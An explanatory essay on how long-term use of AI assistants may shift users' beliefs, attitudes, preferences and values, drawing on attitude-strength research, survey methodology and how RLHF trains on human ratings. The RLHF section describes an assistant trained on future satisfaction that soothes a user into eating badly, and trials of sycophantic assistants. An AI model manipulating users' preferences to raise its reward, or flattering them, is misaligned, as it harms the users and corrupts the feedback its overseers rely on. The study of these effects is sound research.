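# Which User Values Are Vulnerable to Drift Under Long-Term Assistant Interaction

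## User values, drift and how assistants learn from people

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions, give advice and carry out tasks in ordinary language. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. The number of people may be lower, because the company's published method can count someone with two accounts or devices twice (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, 2026). In surveys cited in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), about a quarter of US adults and more than half of UK adults reported using AI every day.

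Months of use on this scale could change what people believe, like, choose or care about. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to measure whether it does. The answer also matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want. Developers train assistants on people's judgements of their answers, and an assistant may have influenced those people.

Joan, an invented user, runs the office of a small building firm. In January she asks an assistant whether to apply for a promotion that would put her in charge of twelve people. In February she quarrels with her brother about who should look after their father, and she brings it up with the assistant about once a week. In April she has it compare second-hand cars. In June her city proposes to charge drivers for entering the centre, and she asks whether that is a good idea. These are ordinary requests. *What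 ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of a 2025 study that OpenAI ran with a Harvard economist, reports that guidance made up 28.3% of ChatGPT conversations, about the same as writing and more than searching for information.

By the end of June, several of Joan's views could differ from what they would otherwise have been. She might think that congestion charges cut traffic by a third, or favour the city's plan. She might want an electric car instead of a petrol one, or take her quarrels to the assistant before she takes them to a friend. She might even put ambition ahead of family duty. Some of these views are probably easier to change than others.

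### Beliefs, attitudes, preferences and values

A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as Joan's estimate of how a congestion charge affects traffic. It can be right or wrong, and evidence can directly support or undermine it. An attitude is an evaluation of something, such as a policy, product, person or practice, as good or bad. Joan's approval of the charge is an example. A preference is a ranking of options that shows in what a person chooses or says they would choose, as when Joan picks an electric car over a petrol one. A value is a general standard, such as honesty, achievement or loyalty to family, that she uses to judge many specific things.

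One can change without the others. Joan may come to believe that the charge works and still oppose it, because it would fall on the firm's plasterers and their vans. She may buy the electric car because the assistant showed her the running costs, while caring as much about the environment as she did in January. A change in what someone buys is therefore poor evidence that their values have changed.

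In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured both a belief and a preference. They randomly assigned people to spend five minutes sharing a recent emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. To measure belief, they asked participants before and after the conversation how much emotional support they thought such a partner could give. To measure preference, they asked whom participants would choose next time. People who talked to the AI rated its emotional support more highly afterwards, including those who had asked for a human, and 70.1% of them chose an AI for the future, against 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Because the researchers randomised the partner and not the belief, the result doesn't establish whether the new belief produced the new preference.

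Writers on AI often use the word "value" loosely. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, follow the philosophical literature in treating values as abstract principles that guide long-term decisions, and point to psychologists' questionnaires for measuring them, such as Shalom Schwartz's scales of basic human values. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a change in values, but its discussion limits the findings to moral judgement. Judging a particular act wrong is an attitude, and a person can revise many such judgements while keeping the standard of honesty or fairness behind them, so a shift in judgements alone does not establish that the standard has changed.

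### Drift and the need for a control group

Drift is a gradual change in a user's beliefs, preferences or values relative to how they would have developed without the assistant. If Joan would have warmed to the congestion charge anyway after reading about it in the local paper, her change of mind is not drift. Now suppose she is as angry with her brother in June as she was in February, but would have made peace with him by April without the assistant. She has drifted even though her attitude to him has not changed. Drift is not necessarily harmful, since a user who gives up a false belief about vaccines because an assistant explained the evidence has also drifted.

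Nobody can observe Joan both with and without the assistant over the same six months. Researchers can, however, take a large number of people and let chance decide who uses one. The two groups should then be alike on average in everything else, and the average drift is roughly

(after − before, with the assistant) − (after − before, without it).

Suppose support for the charge, on a five-point scale, rises from 2.9 to 3.3 among users, while the city's publicity campaign raises it from 2.9 to 3.2 among non-users. Users' support rises by 0.4 points, but only 0.1 of that is drift, because support among non-users also rises by 0.3.

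A simple before-and-after comparison also mixes in influences other than news and publicity. Answering a question once can make people think about it and answer differently the second time. People also tend to seek advice when things are going badly, and bad periods often end by themselves. Joan, for example, began to write about her brother in the worst week of the quarrel, so almost any later week would have looked like an improvement.

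Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. One group's model drew on earlier conversations, another's drew on a survey the participant had filled in, and a third group's had no personal information. Closeness to the model rose by about 0.15 points per session, at much the same rate in all three groups, which is good evidence that personalisation did not drive the increase. Perceived competence and usefulness also rose. By the end, participants found it more acceptable to tell an AI intimate things, by 0.74 points on average. The researchers attribute the rise in closeness to repeated exposure, which is plausible, but every group used an AI and answered the same questions each day, so the design cannot separate the effect of exposure from the effects of the questioning or the passing of time.

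A 28-day trial with 981 people, which Shi and colleagues report alongside their shorter experiments, comes closer to what Joan did. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and the share who would choose an AI for discussing personal issues went from 25.4% to 31.9%. Taken alone, that rise could reflect a month in which the press wrote a lot about chatbots. But the researchers had also assigned the topic of conversation at random, and the topic made a large difference:

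| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, day 1 | Would choose AI, day 28 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 |

Press coverage would have reached all three groups, so it cannot explain the gap of nearly 13 points between the top and bottom rows. The groups started at different levels, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting level. The trial identifies the effect of talking about personal rather than impersonal matters. It had no group that went without AI, so it does not measure the total drift that a month with an assistant produces.

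Randomisation also rules out confounding only for what the researchers randomised. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that people in the same trial who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes on other measures, while the assigned conditions had no significant effect on those measures. Because participants decided how long to talk, heavy use may have caused the worse outcomes, or people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more.

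Fewer studies include a group that uses no AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people that included such a group, alongside groups whose assistants affirmed the user's views, stayed neutral or challenged them. This control was imperfect because its members completed only the first and last surveys, while the other groups answered questions throughout. The trial's main results compare the affirming assistant with the neutral one, which helps developers decide how an assistant should behave. People deciding whether to use an assistant at all need the comparison with no AI.

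Mitchell and colleagues point out that trials have problems too: participants drop out of long studies, volunteers may differ from everyone else, and people who know researchers are logging their conversations may talk differently. Joan, at home with nobody watching, is harder to study than a participant who receives a daily reminder.

### The standard deviation as a unit

Experiments on assistants use different questionnaires and scales, so a shift of 0.3 points may be large on one and trivial on another. Researchers therefore often report shifts in standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation measures how spread out a group's answers are. It is the square root of the average squared distance between each person's answer and the group's average. When answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average.

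Suppose people rate the congestion charge from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), and their answers have an SD of 1 point. A shift of 0.2 SD would then raise the average by 0.2 points, say from 3.0 to 3.2. This could happen because one person in five moved up a point and the rest didn't change, or because some people moved up two points and others moved down one. If the answers follow a bell curve, a person who started in the middle and moved by the average amount would end up above about 58% of the original answers. Few people would notice a change of that size in a friend, but across a large electorate it could decide a close vote.

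Converting a difference in points to standard deviations (SD) depends on how much people's scores vary. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, satisfaction with real-world social interactions, on a seven-point scale, averaged 5.51 with the affirming assistant and 5.70 with the neutral one, a difference of 0.19 points or 0.20 SD. The trial also measured the gap between people's inclination to ask the AI for advice and their inclination to ask friends and family. The two groups differed on this measure by 0.37 points, or 0.19 SD. The second difference is about twice the first in points but nearly equal in SD, because people vary much more in that gap than in their social satisfaction.

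Studies also divide by different measures of spread. Akbulut and colleagues use the spread that remains after their statistical model accounts for lasting differences between participants. This is usually smaller than the full spread of answers in a group, so dividing by it gives a larger effect. Figures in SD from different trials can be compared roughly, but a difference of a few hundredths means little.

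### How assistants learn from human ratings

A language model starts by learning to predict text, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. To turn it into an assistant, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to increase a score, called a reward signal, that is learned from human judgements. The basic method has three steps.

1. **Comparison.** The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. For Joan's quarrel, one answer might tell her that her brother owes her an apology, and the other might ask how he would describe the argument. Developers collect a large number of such choices, from paid raters or from users.
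2. **Reward model.** The developers train a second model to give each answer a score, r, that fits the choices people made. A standard formula sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means that about 73% of choices should go to A. The reward model can then score answers that no person has read.
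3. **Optimisation.** The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the original model, since the scores become unreliable on text unlike anything the raters saw.

Developers have since added other sources of reward, such as written rules and constitutions, but human preference remains a central one. The score is a prediction of what people will approve of. It reflects whether the advice was good for Joan only as far as the rater could tell, and the rater usually decides within minutes, long before anyone knows how things went with her brother.

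The usual methods also treat the person's preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the standard practice as training a system to maximise one static reward function. The system chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of Σ R(s, a, s′), where s is the situation, a is the system's action, s′ is the next situation, and the sum runs over every step of the interaction. R is the same function at each step, so the same reply in the same situation earns the same score in January and in June, whatever has happened to the person in between. This assumption lets developers pool ratings from different months as if one unchanging judge had given them, and it does little harm for questions such as whether a piece of code runs.

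Carroll and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how an assistant could change what someone wants. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. A single fixed reward function cannot represent this change in her wishes. In a second version, developers train the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. Training favours soothing her worries about her health over nagging her about vegetables, because soothing produces more satisfaction. Alice ends up eating badly and is sincerely content. She would now give the assistant top marks, although the outcome would have horrified her when she made her first request. Carroll and colleagues use the example to motivate a formal model, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), in which the system's actions can change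 the person's reward function.

This raises two questions. The first is which of a person's beliefs, preferences and values change with long use of an assistant, and by how much. Psychologists have for decades studied attitude strength (how durable an attitude is and how much it affects thought and behaviour), including why some attitudes change more easily than others. Their findings yield predictions that trials of assistants can test. The second question is what happens when an assistant is trained on feedback from someone who has changed in this way. One user's altered ratings would have little effect among those of thousands of others. They would matter more if an assistant learned from that user alone, or if it had influenced a great many users in the same direction. In either case, a reward model would treat the altered ratings as evidence of what people want, and nothing in the data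 would show that the assistant had influenced them.

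## What makes an attitude resist change

In 1934 the sociologist Richard LaPiere compared what American hotel and restaurant owners said about serving Chinese guests with how they treated a visiting Chinese couple. Their stated attitudes were much more hostile than their behaviour. Many later studies found similar gaps, as Tormala and Rucker (2025) recount in *Attitudes*, and in 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker concluded that attitudes predict behaviour poorly. Researchers then began to ask which attitudes do predict it. The general answer, which Miller and Peterson (2004) summarise in *Theoretical and Empirical Implications of Attitude Strength*, is that only strong ones do. An attitude's strength also helps to predict whether it will change.

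### Strength and the attributes that predict it

The psychologists Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty defined attitude strength in 1995 as "the extent to which attitudes manifest the qualities of durability and impactfulness". A durable attitude resists challenges and stays stable over time, and an impactful one affects how a person thinks and acts. If Joan's support for the congestion charge were strong in all four respects, she would keep it after hearing a good argument about the cost to plasterers and still have it at Christmas. She would also tend to read an ambiguous traffic report as good news, and she would vote for the councillor behind the plan.

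An attitude can be stable without being resistant if nothing has challenged it. In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire studied beliefs that almost everyone accepts, such as that people should brush their teeth every day. Participants endorsed these beliefs strongly but gave way easily when they met opposing arguments. Tormala and Rucker attribute this to the participants' lack of practice in defending the beliefs. If nobody mentions the congestion charge to Joan for six months, her unchanged view is weak evidence that she would resist an argument against it.

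Researchers predict an attitude's strength by measuring strength attributes, such as how important the attitude is to a person or how certain they are of it. In *Attitude strength*, Luttrell and Sawicki (2020) argue for keeping these attributes separate from strength itself. Certainty usually goes with durability and impact, but under some conditions it fails to predict them or has the opposite effect. Researchers could not discover those conditions if they defined strength as certainty.

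**Importance** is how much a person cares about an attitude. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how important an issue is to them personally. In studies that Miller and Peterson review, people who found an issue personally important were more likely to vote on it, write to politicians and give money to lobbying groups, while people who only thought it important for the nation were not. Importance protects an attitude mainly through motivation, since people who care about an issue look for information about it, think it over and get upset when someone attacks their view.

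**Knowledge** helps people defend an attitude because it lets them think of counterarguments. Researchers measure it by testing what people can recall about a subject or by asking how much they think they know, and the two measures often correlate only weakly. Tormala and Rucker note, for example, that people feel more knowledgeable when they have internet access, even after researchers account for what they actually know.

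The psychologist Penny Visser and colleagues measured importance and knowledge together and related each to how people reacted to new events and evidence. *Emerging perspectives on the structure and function of attitude strength* (Eaton, Majka and Visser, 2008) reports the coefficients below. A positive coefficient means people higher on the attribute showed more of the reaction.

| Reaction | Importance | Knowledge |
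|---|---|---|
| Attitude moved towards the middle after conflicting evidence | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Person felt their attitude had become more extreme | 0.29 | −0.09 |
| Negative feelings about a law they opposed | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| Negative feelings about a speech they opposed | 0.33 | −0.14 |
| Wish for more information | 0.67 | 0.02 |

The 0.12 and the 0.29 are only marginally significant. Even so, the top row doesn't fit well with the idea that knowledge simply protects attitudes. That idea rests partly on earlier experiments in which well-informed people were harder to persuade. Perhaps knowledge helps people rebut a one-sided message but also see the force of mixed evidence. If so, someone who knows a lot about road pricing but doesn't much care about it could be quite open to a balanced briefing.

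**Certainty** is a person's confidence in an attitude. Researchers measure it by asking people how sure they are, and sometimes separate clarity (knowing what one's attitude is) from correctness (believing that it is the right one). People who feel certain generally examine new information less closely, so it is less likely to change their minds. Tormala and Rucker describe an experiment in which Geoffrey Haddock and colleagues asked people for either three or seven arguments for their own view of doctor-assisted suicide. Among people with moderate views, those asked for three felt more certain afterwards than those asked for seven. Seven arguments are harder to think of, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that their case was poor.

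Resisting an argument can increase certainty. In one experiment, researchers gave everyone the same message against their view but told some people that its arguments were strong and others that they were weak. Nobody's attitude moved towards the message, but only those who believed they had resisted strong arguments became more certain of their view. Measuring only which side people were on would have missed this change.

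**Accessibility** is how easily an attitude comes to mind. Researchers measure it by timing how long people take to answer a question about the attitude, for instance from the end of a telephone interviewer's question to the start of the answer. An attitude that comes to mind quickly can bias how a person interprets new information before they have considered it. Russell Fazio and colleagues had people record their attitudes to a set of puzzles either once or three times, and those who recorded them three times answered faster when asked about them later. In the same way, Joan's weekly complaints about her brother could make her resentment come to mind faster, even if she learned nothing new about him.

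**Ambivalence** means having both favourable and unfavourable reactions to the same thing, and it usually makes an attitude weaker. On an ordinary scale from "oppose" to "support", people who are torn and people who don't care may both choose the midpoint, so researchers ask about favourable reactions (P) and unfavourable ones (N) separately. A common formula for ambivalence is (P + N)/2 − |P − N|. If Joan rates both the good and bad sides of the charge at 4 out of 4, she scores 4, while a colleague who rates both at 0 scores 0.

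People can also report how torn they feel, and the formula predicts these reports only modestly well. In a study that Tormala and Rucker describe, participants read twelve traits of a stranger, in one of thirteen mixtures from all good to all bad. The formula predicts the most ambivalence at six good and six bad traits, but participants felt most ambivalent at seven good and five bad, so unfavourable information seems to count slightly more.

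**Extremity** is the distance between an attitude and the neutral point. The psychologist John Bassili asked people about employment quotas, pornography laws and hate speech, raised a counterargument to each answer, and asked whether it changed their view. The more extreme the first answer, the less people adjusted it. Part of the protection may be that a person at the end of a scale can move some way without changing sides, which also matters for behaviour. In a study of US congressional elections where candidates were rated from 1 to 9, the difference between a 4 and a 6 mattered much more for how people voted than the difference between a 6 and a 9. A small drift across the neutral point may therefore change more votes than a larger drift that stays on one side.

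**Moral conviction** is the belief that one's attitude is based on right and wrong. Researchers measure it by asking people how much their attitude reflects their moral beliefs. Someone who thinks a practice is wrong may consider its cost or convenience irrelevant, so practical arguments have little effect. Andrew Luttrell and colleagues gave people false feedback that their attitudes were based on either morality or tradition. People's attitudes predicted their intentions better when they believed the basis was moral, even though the feedback contained no information about the issue.

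### One property or many

These attributes tend to rise together. People who care about an issue usually know more about it, and people with extreme views are usually more certain of them. Some researchers have inferred that the attributes reflect one or two underlying properties and averaged them into a single strength score. Others treat each attribute as distinct.

Eaton and colleagues show that the same data can support both positions. In 1998 Visser measured six attributes of people's attitudes to capital punishment and found two groups using exploratory factor analysis, which looks for measures that vary together. Importance, knowledge and amount of thought belonged mainly to the first group, with loadings of 0.78, 0.86 and 0.88 (a loading near 1 means that a measure follows the group very closely). Certainty, extremity and the consistency of feelings with beliefs belonged to the second.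 This result suggests that importance and knowledge are two signs of the same thing.

Visser then ran a confirmatory factor analysis on the same correlations. This method measures how badly a specified model fits the data. On the index she used, RMSEA, values of 0.06 or lower count as acceptable. A model that treated importance and knowledge as one property scored 0.37 for capital punishment and 0.39 for abortion. A model that treated them as two related properties scored 0.03 and 0.06.

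Eaton and colleagues argue that more factor analysis won't settle the matter, and that researchers should compare the attributes' causes and effects instead. Height and weight are also correlated, but in adults diet changes only weight. Importance grew out of people's material interests, their values and the concerns of people close to them, whereas knowledge came from following the news. Importance and certainty also had different effects in an election study. Both predicted an intention to vote (coefficients of 1.84 and 1.03), but only importance predicted who actually voted (2.02, against a non-significant −0.34 for certainty). People who were certain of their policy views were less likely to find a rival candidate acceptable, but importance did not predict this.

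A 2006 review by Visser, George Bizer and Jon Krosnick found no two attributes with the same causes and the same effects. Eaton and colleagues conclude that attitude strength is an "umbrella term" for several kinds of outcome and may not be a psychological property at all. Visser took part in much of this work, so the studies' agreement is less independent than it looks. But Tormala and Rucker reach a similar conclusion from other experiments, which changed people's certainty without changing their ambivalence. The evidence now favors treating the attributes as separate. A combined score may still be good enough for a rough forecast, though it would hide cases in which one attribute makes an attitude more resistant to change and another makes it less so.

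### When certainty makes an attitude less stable

The best-studied case involves certainty and ambivalence. Joshua Clarkson and colleagues told people about a new department store, separately varying how mixed the information was and how certain people felt about their view of the store, then presented a message that challenged that view. Certainty made people harder to persuade when their attitude was one-sided, as the usual account predicts, but easier to persuade when it was mixed. Tormala and Rucker's explanation is that one-sided attitudes tend to resist persuasion, mixed ones tend to give way, and certainty amplifies whichever tendency is already there.

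A new department store is an artificial subject, and the first studies of how ambivalence and certainty affect stability over time relied on college students and on issues that seemed likely to produce change. Luttrell, Petty and Briñol, in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, tested the idea on registered Florida voters' attitudes to abortion. They found the same interaction, in that certainty went with greater stability only when people had few mixed feelings. In the earlier studies, certainty had gone with less stability when people had many mixed feelings. The researchers didn't assign the voters' ambivalence or certainty, so some other difference between the voters could have contributed, though the department-store experiment makes a causal explanation more plausible. Siev and Petty (2026), in *Attitude strength and consumer behavior*,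 likewise report conditions under which the usual effects of certainty and ambivalence reverse.

A short questionnaire that measures only certainty may fail to predict drift. Joan, for example, might say she is very sure what she thinks of the congestion charge, even if she thinks it would both clean the air and hurt the firm. Her answer would class her attitude as strong, although a month of conversations that dwelt on one side could well move it.

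### How measurement error imitates change

Researchers often measure stability with a test–retest correlation. They ask the same people the same question twice and calculate how closely the two sets of answers match, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (everyone keeps the same relative position). A low correlation can mean that attitudes changed, but random errors also lower it, even if nobody's attitude changes. People misread questions, press the wrong key, or hesitate between a 3 and a 4 and choose differently each time.

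The correction uses reliability, the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people. If the errors on the two occasions are unrelated,

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability at time 1 × reliability at time 2).

Suppose a thousand people rate a congestion charge in January and again in June, their answers correlate at 0.60, and the question's reliability is 0.75 both times. Corrected for measurement error, the correlation is 0.60 / √(0.75 × 0.75) = 0.80, so opinions were considerably more stable than they appear from the raw correlation.

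Measurement error affects individual changes even more. If the answers have a variance of 1 on each occasion, the variance of the change from January to June is 2 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.80. Error contributes 0.25 each time, or 0.50 in total, which leaves 0.30 for real change. More than half of the apparent change is therefore noise, and a researcher who assumed that everyone with a different answer in June had changed their mind would greatly overstate the number who had.

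Reliability is hard to observe directly, but a third survey can help estimate it. Suppose the researchers ask again in November, and the June and November answers also correlate at 0.60, while the January and November answers correlate at 0.48. Real change accumulates over the longer gap, while random error affects each survey equally, so reliability is (0.60 × 0.60) / 0.48 = 0.75. This calculation assumes that the question is equally reliable each time and that, once a person's June attitude is known, their January attitude adds nothing to predicting their November one. The estimate will be wrong if people remember and repeat their earlier answers.

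Even a perfectly corrected correlation can't detect a shift that is the same for everyone, because it reflects only people's relative positions. If an assistant moved every user half a point in favour of the charge, the correlation would stay at 1. Detecting that kind of drift requires comparing the averages of users and non-users. Random error is less of a problem for averages because it tends to cancel out across a large group. It makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

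### Age and openness to change

Research on age shows how much it can matter to correct for unreliable answers. Krosnick and Duane Alwin found in 1989 that political attitudes appeared less stable in old age, but only because the oldest respondents answered less reliably. Stability is also an imperfect measure of resistance to change because it depends on how often a person's views are challenged as well as how easily they change. A student who has just left home may face more challenges to their views than a settled fifty-year-old.

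In *Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle*, Visser and Krosnick (1998) gave adults of all ages the same challenge to their views. In a telephone survey, interviewers asked 1,511 US adults whether the United States should use its military in an imaginary conflict, and then whether they would change their minds if the United Nations recommended the opposite. Overall, 46% said they would. The fitted rate fell by roughly 15 percentage points between age 18 and about 60, then began to rise. In a second survey, of 1,113 people around San Francisco, interviewers raised counterarguments to people's views on four policies concerning race. The youngest and oldest adults again changed most.

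Some of those people may just have been agreeing with the interviewer, so a third survey, of 505 people in Ohio, contained no opposing argument. Respondents answered a series of questions about the possible consequences of global warming and were randomly assigned to give their overall opinion of it before or after those questions. Those who gave it after were 16 percentage points more likely to call global warming bad. The effect was again largest among the youngest and oldest respondents.

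Further surveys found that importance, certainty and perceived knowledge all peak in middle age, which may explain the pattern. Most people instead believe that openness to change declines steadily throughout life. The three surveys compared people of different ages at one time, so the results may partly reflect differences between generations that the researchers' adjustments for education, sex and race did not remove. The age effects were also small (0.15 SD for the downward trend and 0.12 SD for the curve in the combined data), so a user's age would be a poor guide to whether that person will drift.

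### When strong attitudes are easier to move

*Attitude Strength* (2023), a review of what has changed since Krosnick and Petty edited their 1995 book on the subject, gives reasons to doubt that weak attitudes always change first. One reason concerns measurement. Researchers used to sort the attributes of attitudes into those that people can report and those that a test must reveal, but the review recommends measuring each attribute both ways. For example, someone who feels well informed about vaccines may react to the same advice differently than someone who is well informed.

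People can also defend weak attitudes. The review describes how people whose attitudes feel threatened or uncertain may act to restore their confidence, sometimes more extremely than people with strong attitudes. In experiments that Tormala and Rucker describe, people who felt unsure of their views were more inclined than confident people to choose reading material that agreed with them, provided the material was unfamiliar. An unsure user might similarly ask an assistant questions that steer it towards reassurance, and end up holding the original view more firmly.

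*Attitude Strength* reports recent research suggesting that some persuasion techniques may work better on stronger attitudes, which is the most direct challenge to the rule that strong attitudes resist change. Scholars had assumed that virtually every technique works better on weaker ones. Part of the reason may be how well a message matches the basis of an attitude. Emotional attitudes tend to be more stable and held more confidently than others. Yet when Leandre Fabrigar and Richard Petty told people about a fictional sea animal called a lemphur, a gruesome description of one attacking someone changed attitudes based on feeling more than attitudes based on facts. Those attitudes were only minutes old, so the experiment shows that the match matters but not how much it would matter for a view someone has held for years.

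Luttrell and colleagues gave people a message against recycling that stressed either moral harm or cost and feasibility. People responded more to the message that matched the basis of their attitude, whether moral or practical. Moral conviction usually protects an attitude, but here it left the attitude open to moral arguments. If Joan opposes a congestion charge because she thinks it is unfair to low-paid drivers, traffic forecasts may not change her mind, but an argument about children breathing exhaust fumes outside their school might.

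## Opinions, tastes and values that people hold weakly

Measuring the strength of an attitude only makes sense if the person has one, and on many subjects people don't until somebody asks. If an interviewer asked Joan whether her city should lease its car parks to a private company, she would probably give an answer even if she had never thought about it. Researchers have found a similar weakness in preferences between options that are hard to compare, such as two second-hand cars, and, more surprisingly, in general values such as equality, which almost everyone endorses and few people have ever had to defend.

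### Opinions formed when somebody asks

Between 1956 and 1960, interviewers asked the same American adults the same policy questions up to three times, about two years apart. The political scientist Philip Converse analysed the answers in 1964. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. People's loyalty to a political party was much more stable, as were the positions of members of Congress. Converse estimated from congressional votes that 18 in 20 members would take the same side on similar questions after two years.

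Converse also found that people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have predicted better, because less time had passed. He concluded that some people had fixed opinions and nearly everyone else was answering at random. For example, if 30% of people never change and the other 70% toss a coin each time, the 30% and half of the rest will give the same answer in any two interviews, which makes 65%. This model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, which asked whether government or private business should provide housing and electricity. Converse estimated that fewer than one in five adults had real opinions on it.

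Zaller and Feldman's *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) describes the main reply, which came from Christopher Achen, Robert Erikson and others, who argued that most people do have stable attitudes, but that survey questions are vague and people struggle to match their views to the options offered. Once they corrected for measurement error, the underlying attitudes looked very stable. Zaller and Feldman object that this "error" typically makes up half or more of the variation in answers, and that nobody had explained where it came from.

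Their own explanation starts from "considerations", their term for reasons to favour one side of an issue. Most people hold considerations on both sides. When asked for an opinion, they average the ones that happen to come to mind, which are more likely to be ones they have thought about recently. One teacher told interviewers in May that the government should spend more, because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts, because government had grown too big, and didn't mention schools.

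Suppose that 80% of a woman's considerations favour a congestion charge. If she answers from the first one that comes to mind, she will support the charge 80% of the time, and her answers in two interviews will match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If three considerations come to mind and she goes with the majority, she will support it about 90% of the time, and her answers will match about 81% of the time. This may be why people who know more about politics give steadier answers. In both cases her answers vary around a stable leaning, as the measurement-error account also predicts, so repeating the question can't show which account is right.

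Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 survey that also asked people what they were thinking about. Interviewers spoke to 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June, and coders sorted each remark by the side it favoured. Among the half of the sample who explained their answers afterwards, people whose remarks over both months were evenly split gave the same answer in both interviews 50% to 59% of the time, depending on the issue. People whose remarks all favoured one side did so 87% to 96% of the time. Some of the evenly split groups had only seven members, so their percentages are rough, but the other half of the sample showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

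What people said in a single interview hardly predicted whether they would change their answer. People often held conflicting considerations without noticing, because only one side came to mind each time. A questionnaire asking people how torn they feel would probably have missed the teacher's conflicting considerations.

The order of questions also affects answers in ways that random error cannot explain. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, but 73% were willing when interviewers had first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. The earlier question presumably made people consider fairness. Attitudes that people consider important usually resist change, but in experiments by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues, earlier questions shifted answers by an average of 19 percentage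 points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and thought it very important. Other people's answers didn't shift at all.

*Attitudes and Attitude Change* (Albarracin and Shavitt, 2018) concludes that people most likely recall part of an attitude and construct the rest on the spot. This fits the evidence better than the view that attitudes are entirely recalled or entirely constructed, and it gives an assistant two ways to influence an opinion. One is to change which considerations come to mind. Suppose the assistant mentions the firm's plasterers, and this doubles the weight of every consideration against the charge. Someone with an 80% chance of supporting the charge would then have odds of 80 to 40, or a 67% chance. A 50% chance would fall to 33%, but a 95% chance would fall only to 90%. None of these people would have learned anything, and the effect should fade as they think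 about other things.

The other way is to add considerations the person didn't have before, and these may last. Months of conversation could do both, since an assistant that brings up the plasterers every week would keep a temporary influence going. A survey taken right after a conversation can't separate the two effects, so researchers need to ask again after a break.

People can be hard to influence even on subjects they know little about. Someone who knows almost nothing about tax policy, for example, can still hate taxes for forty years. Zaller later wrote that his 1992 book on public opinion had neglected views that political leaders have little influence over, such as racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes.

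### Preferences constructed while choosing

People can also construct a preference while they are making a choice. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people may rank the same two gambles in opposite orders depending on how the question is put. Consider this pair:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings per play |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | £10 | £9 |
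| B | 15% | £60 | £9 |

In some pairs of gambles, most people would rather play the safer one, but many of the same people set a higher minimum selling price on the riskier one. Suppose Joan picks the safer gamble, A, over the riskier one, B, but prices A at £8 and B at £14. If she meant all of these answers, a trader could sell her B for £14, swap it for A, which she prefers, and then buy A back for £8, leaving her with no gamble and £6 less than she started with.

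The usual explanation is that each question draws attention to a different feature. A price is an amount of money, so people setting one start from the prize and don't reduce it enough for the poor chance of winning. People choosing between bets focus more on the chance. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect came from poorly designed experiments, but they still found it in experiments they had designed to remove it.

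Slovic and others concluded that people in these experiments have no ranking stored in memory. They work one out when asked, and the question affects the method they use. People are most likely to do this when the options are unfamiliar, when each is better in some respect, or when they must put a number on something they don't usually measure. Preferences are more settled when someone has made the same choice many times and lived with the results. For example, the wording of a question won't change whether someone says they take sugar in their tea.

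When she chooses a car, she knows that she dislikes a noisy engine, but she has probably never decided how many pounds a quiet one is worth, or how to weigh fifty extra miles of range against a larger boot. An assistant that compares two cars for her has to choose which facts to list first and which to leave out. She may choose the electric car if it leads with running costs and the petrol one if it leads with the purchase price, and she could sincerely report either choice as her preference. A reward model trained on her choice would treat it the same way as her dislike of sugar.

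Constructed preferences can still have lasting effects. Joan might have chosen a different car on another day, but she will keep this one for years and get used to it.

### Values that people have never had to defend

Values may be poorly defended even though people have held them since childhood and say they are important. In this they may resemble the belief in daily tooth-brushing, which gave way easily in William McGuire's experiments. McGuire called such beliefs cultural truisms, because they are so widely shared that people almost never hear anyone question them.

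In 1961 McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested two ways of protecting truisms about health. Before reading an attack on a truism, some participants worked with arguments in its favour, while others worked with a few arguments against it and rebuttals of them. The second method protected the belief better. McGuire called it inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine that exposes the body to a weakened virus. It warns people that others can attack the belief, which motivates them to defend it, and gives them practice in doing so. Later studies found that it also protects against arguments that the inoculation didn't include.

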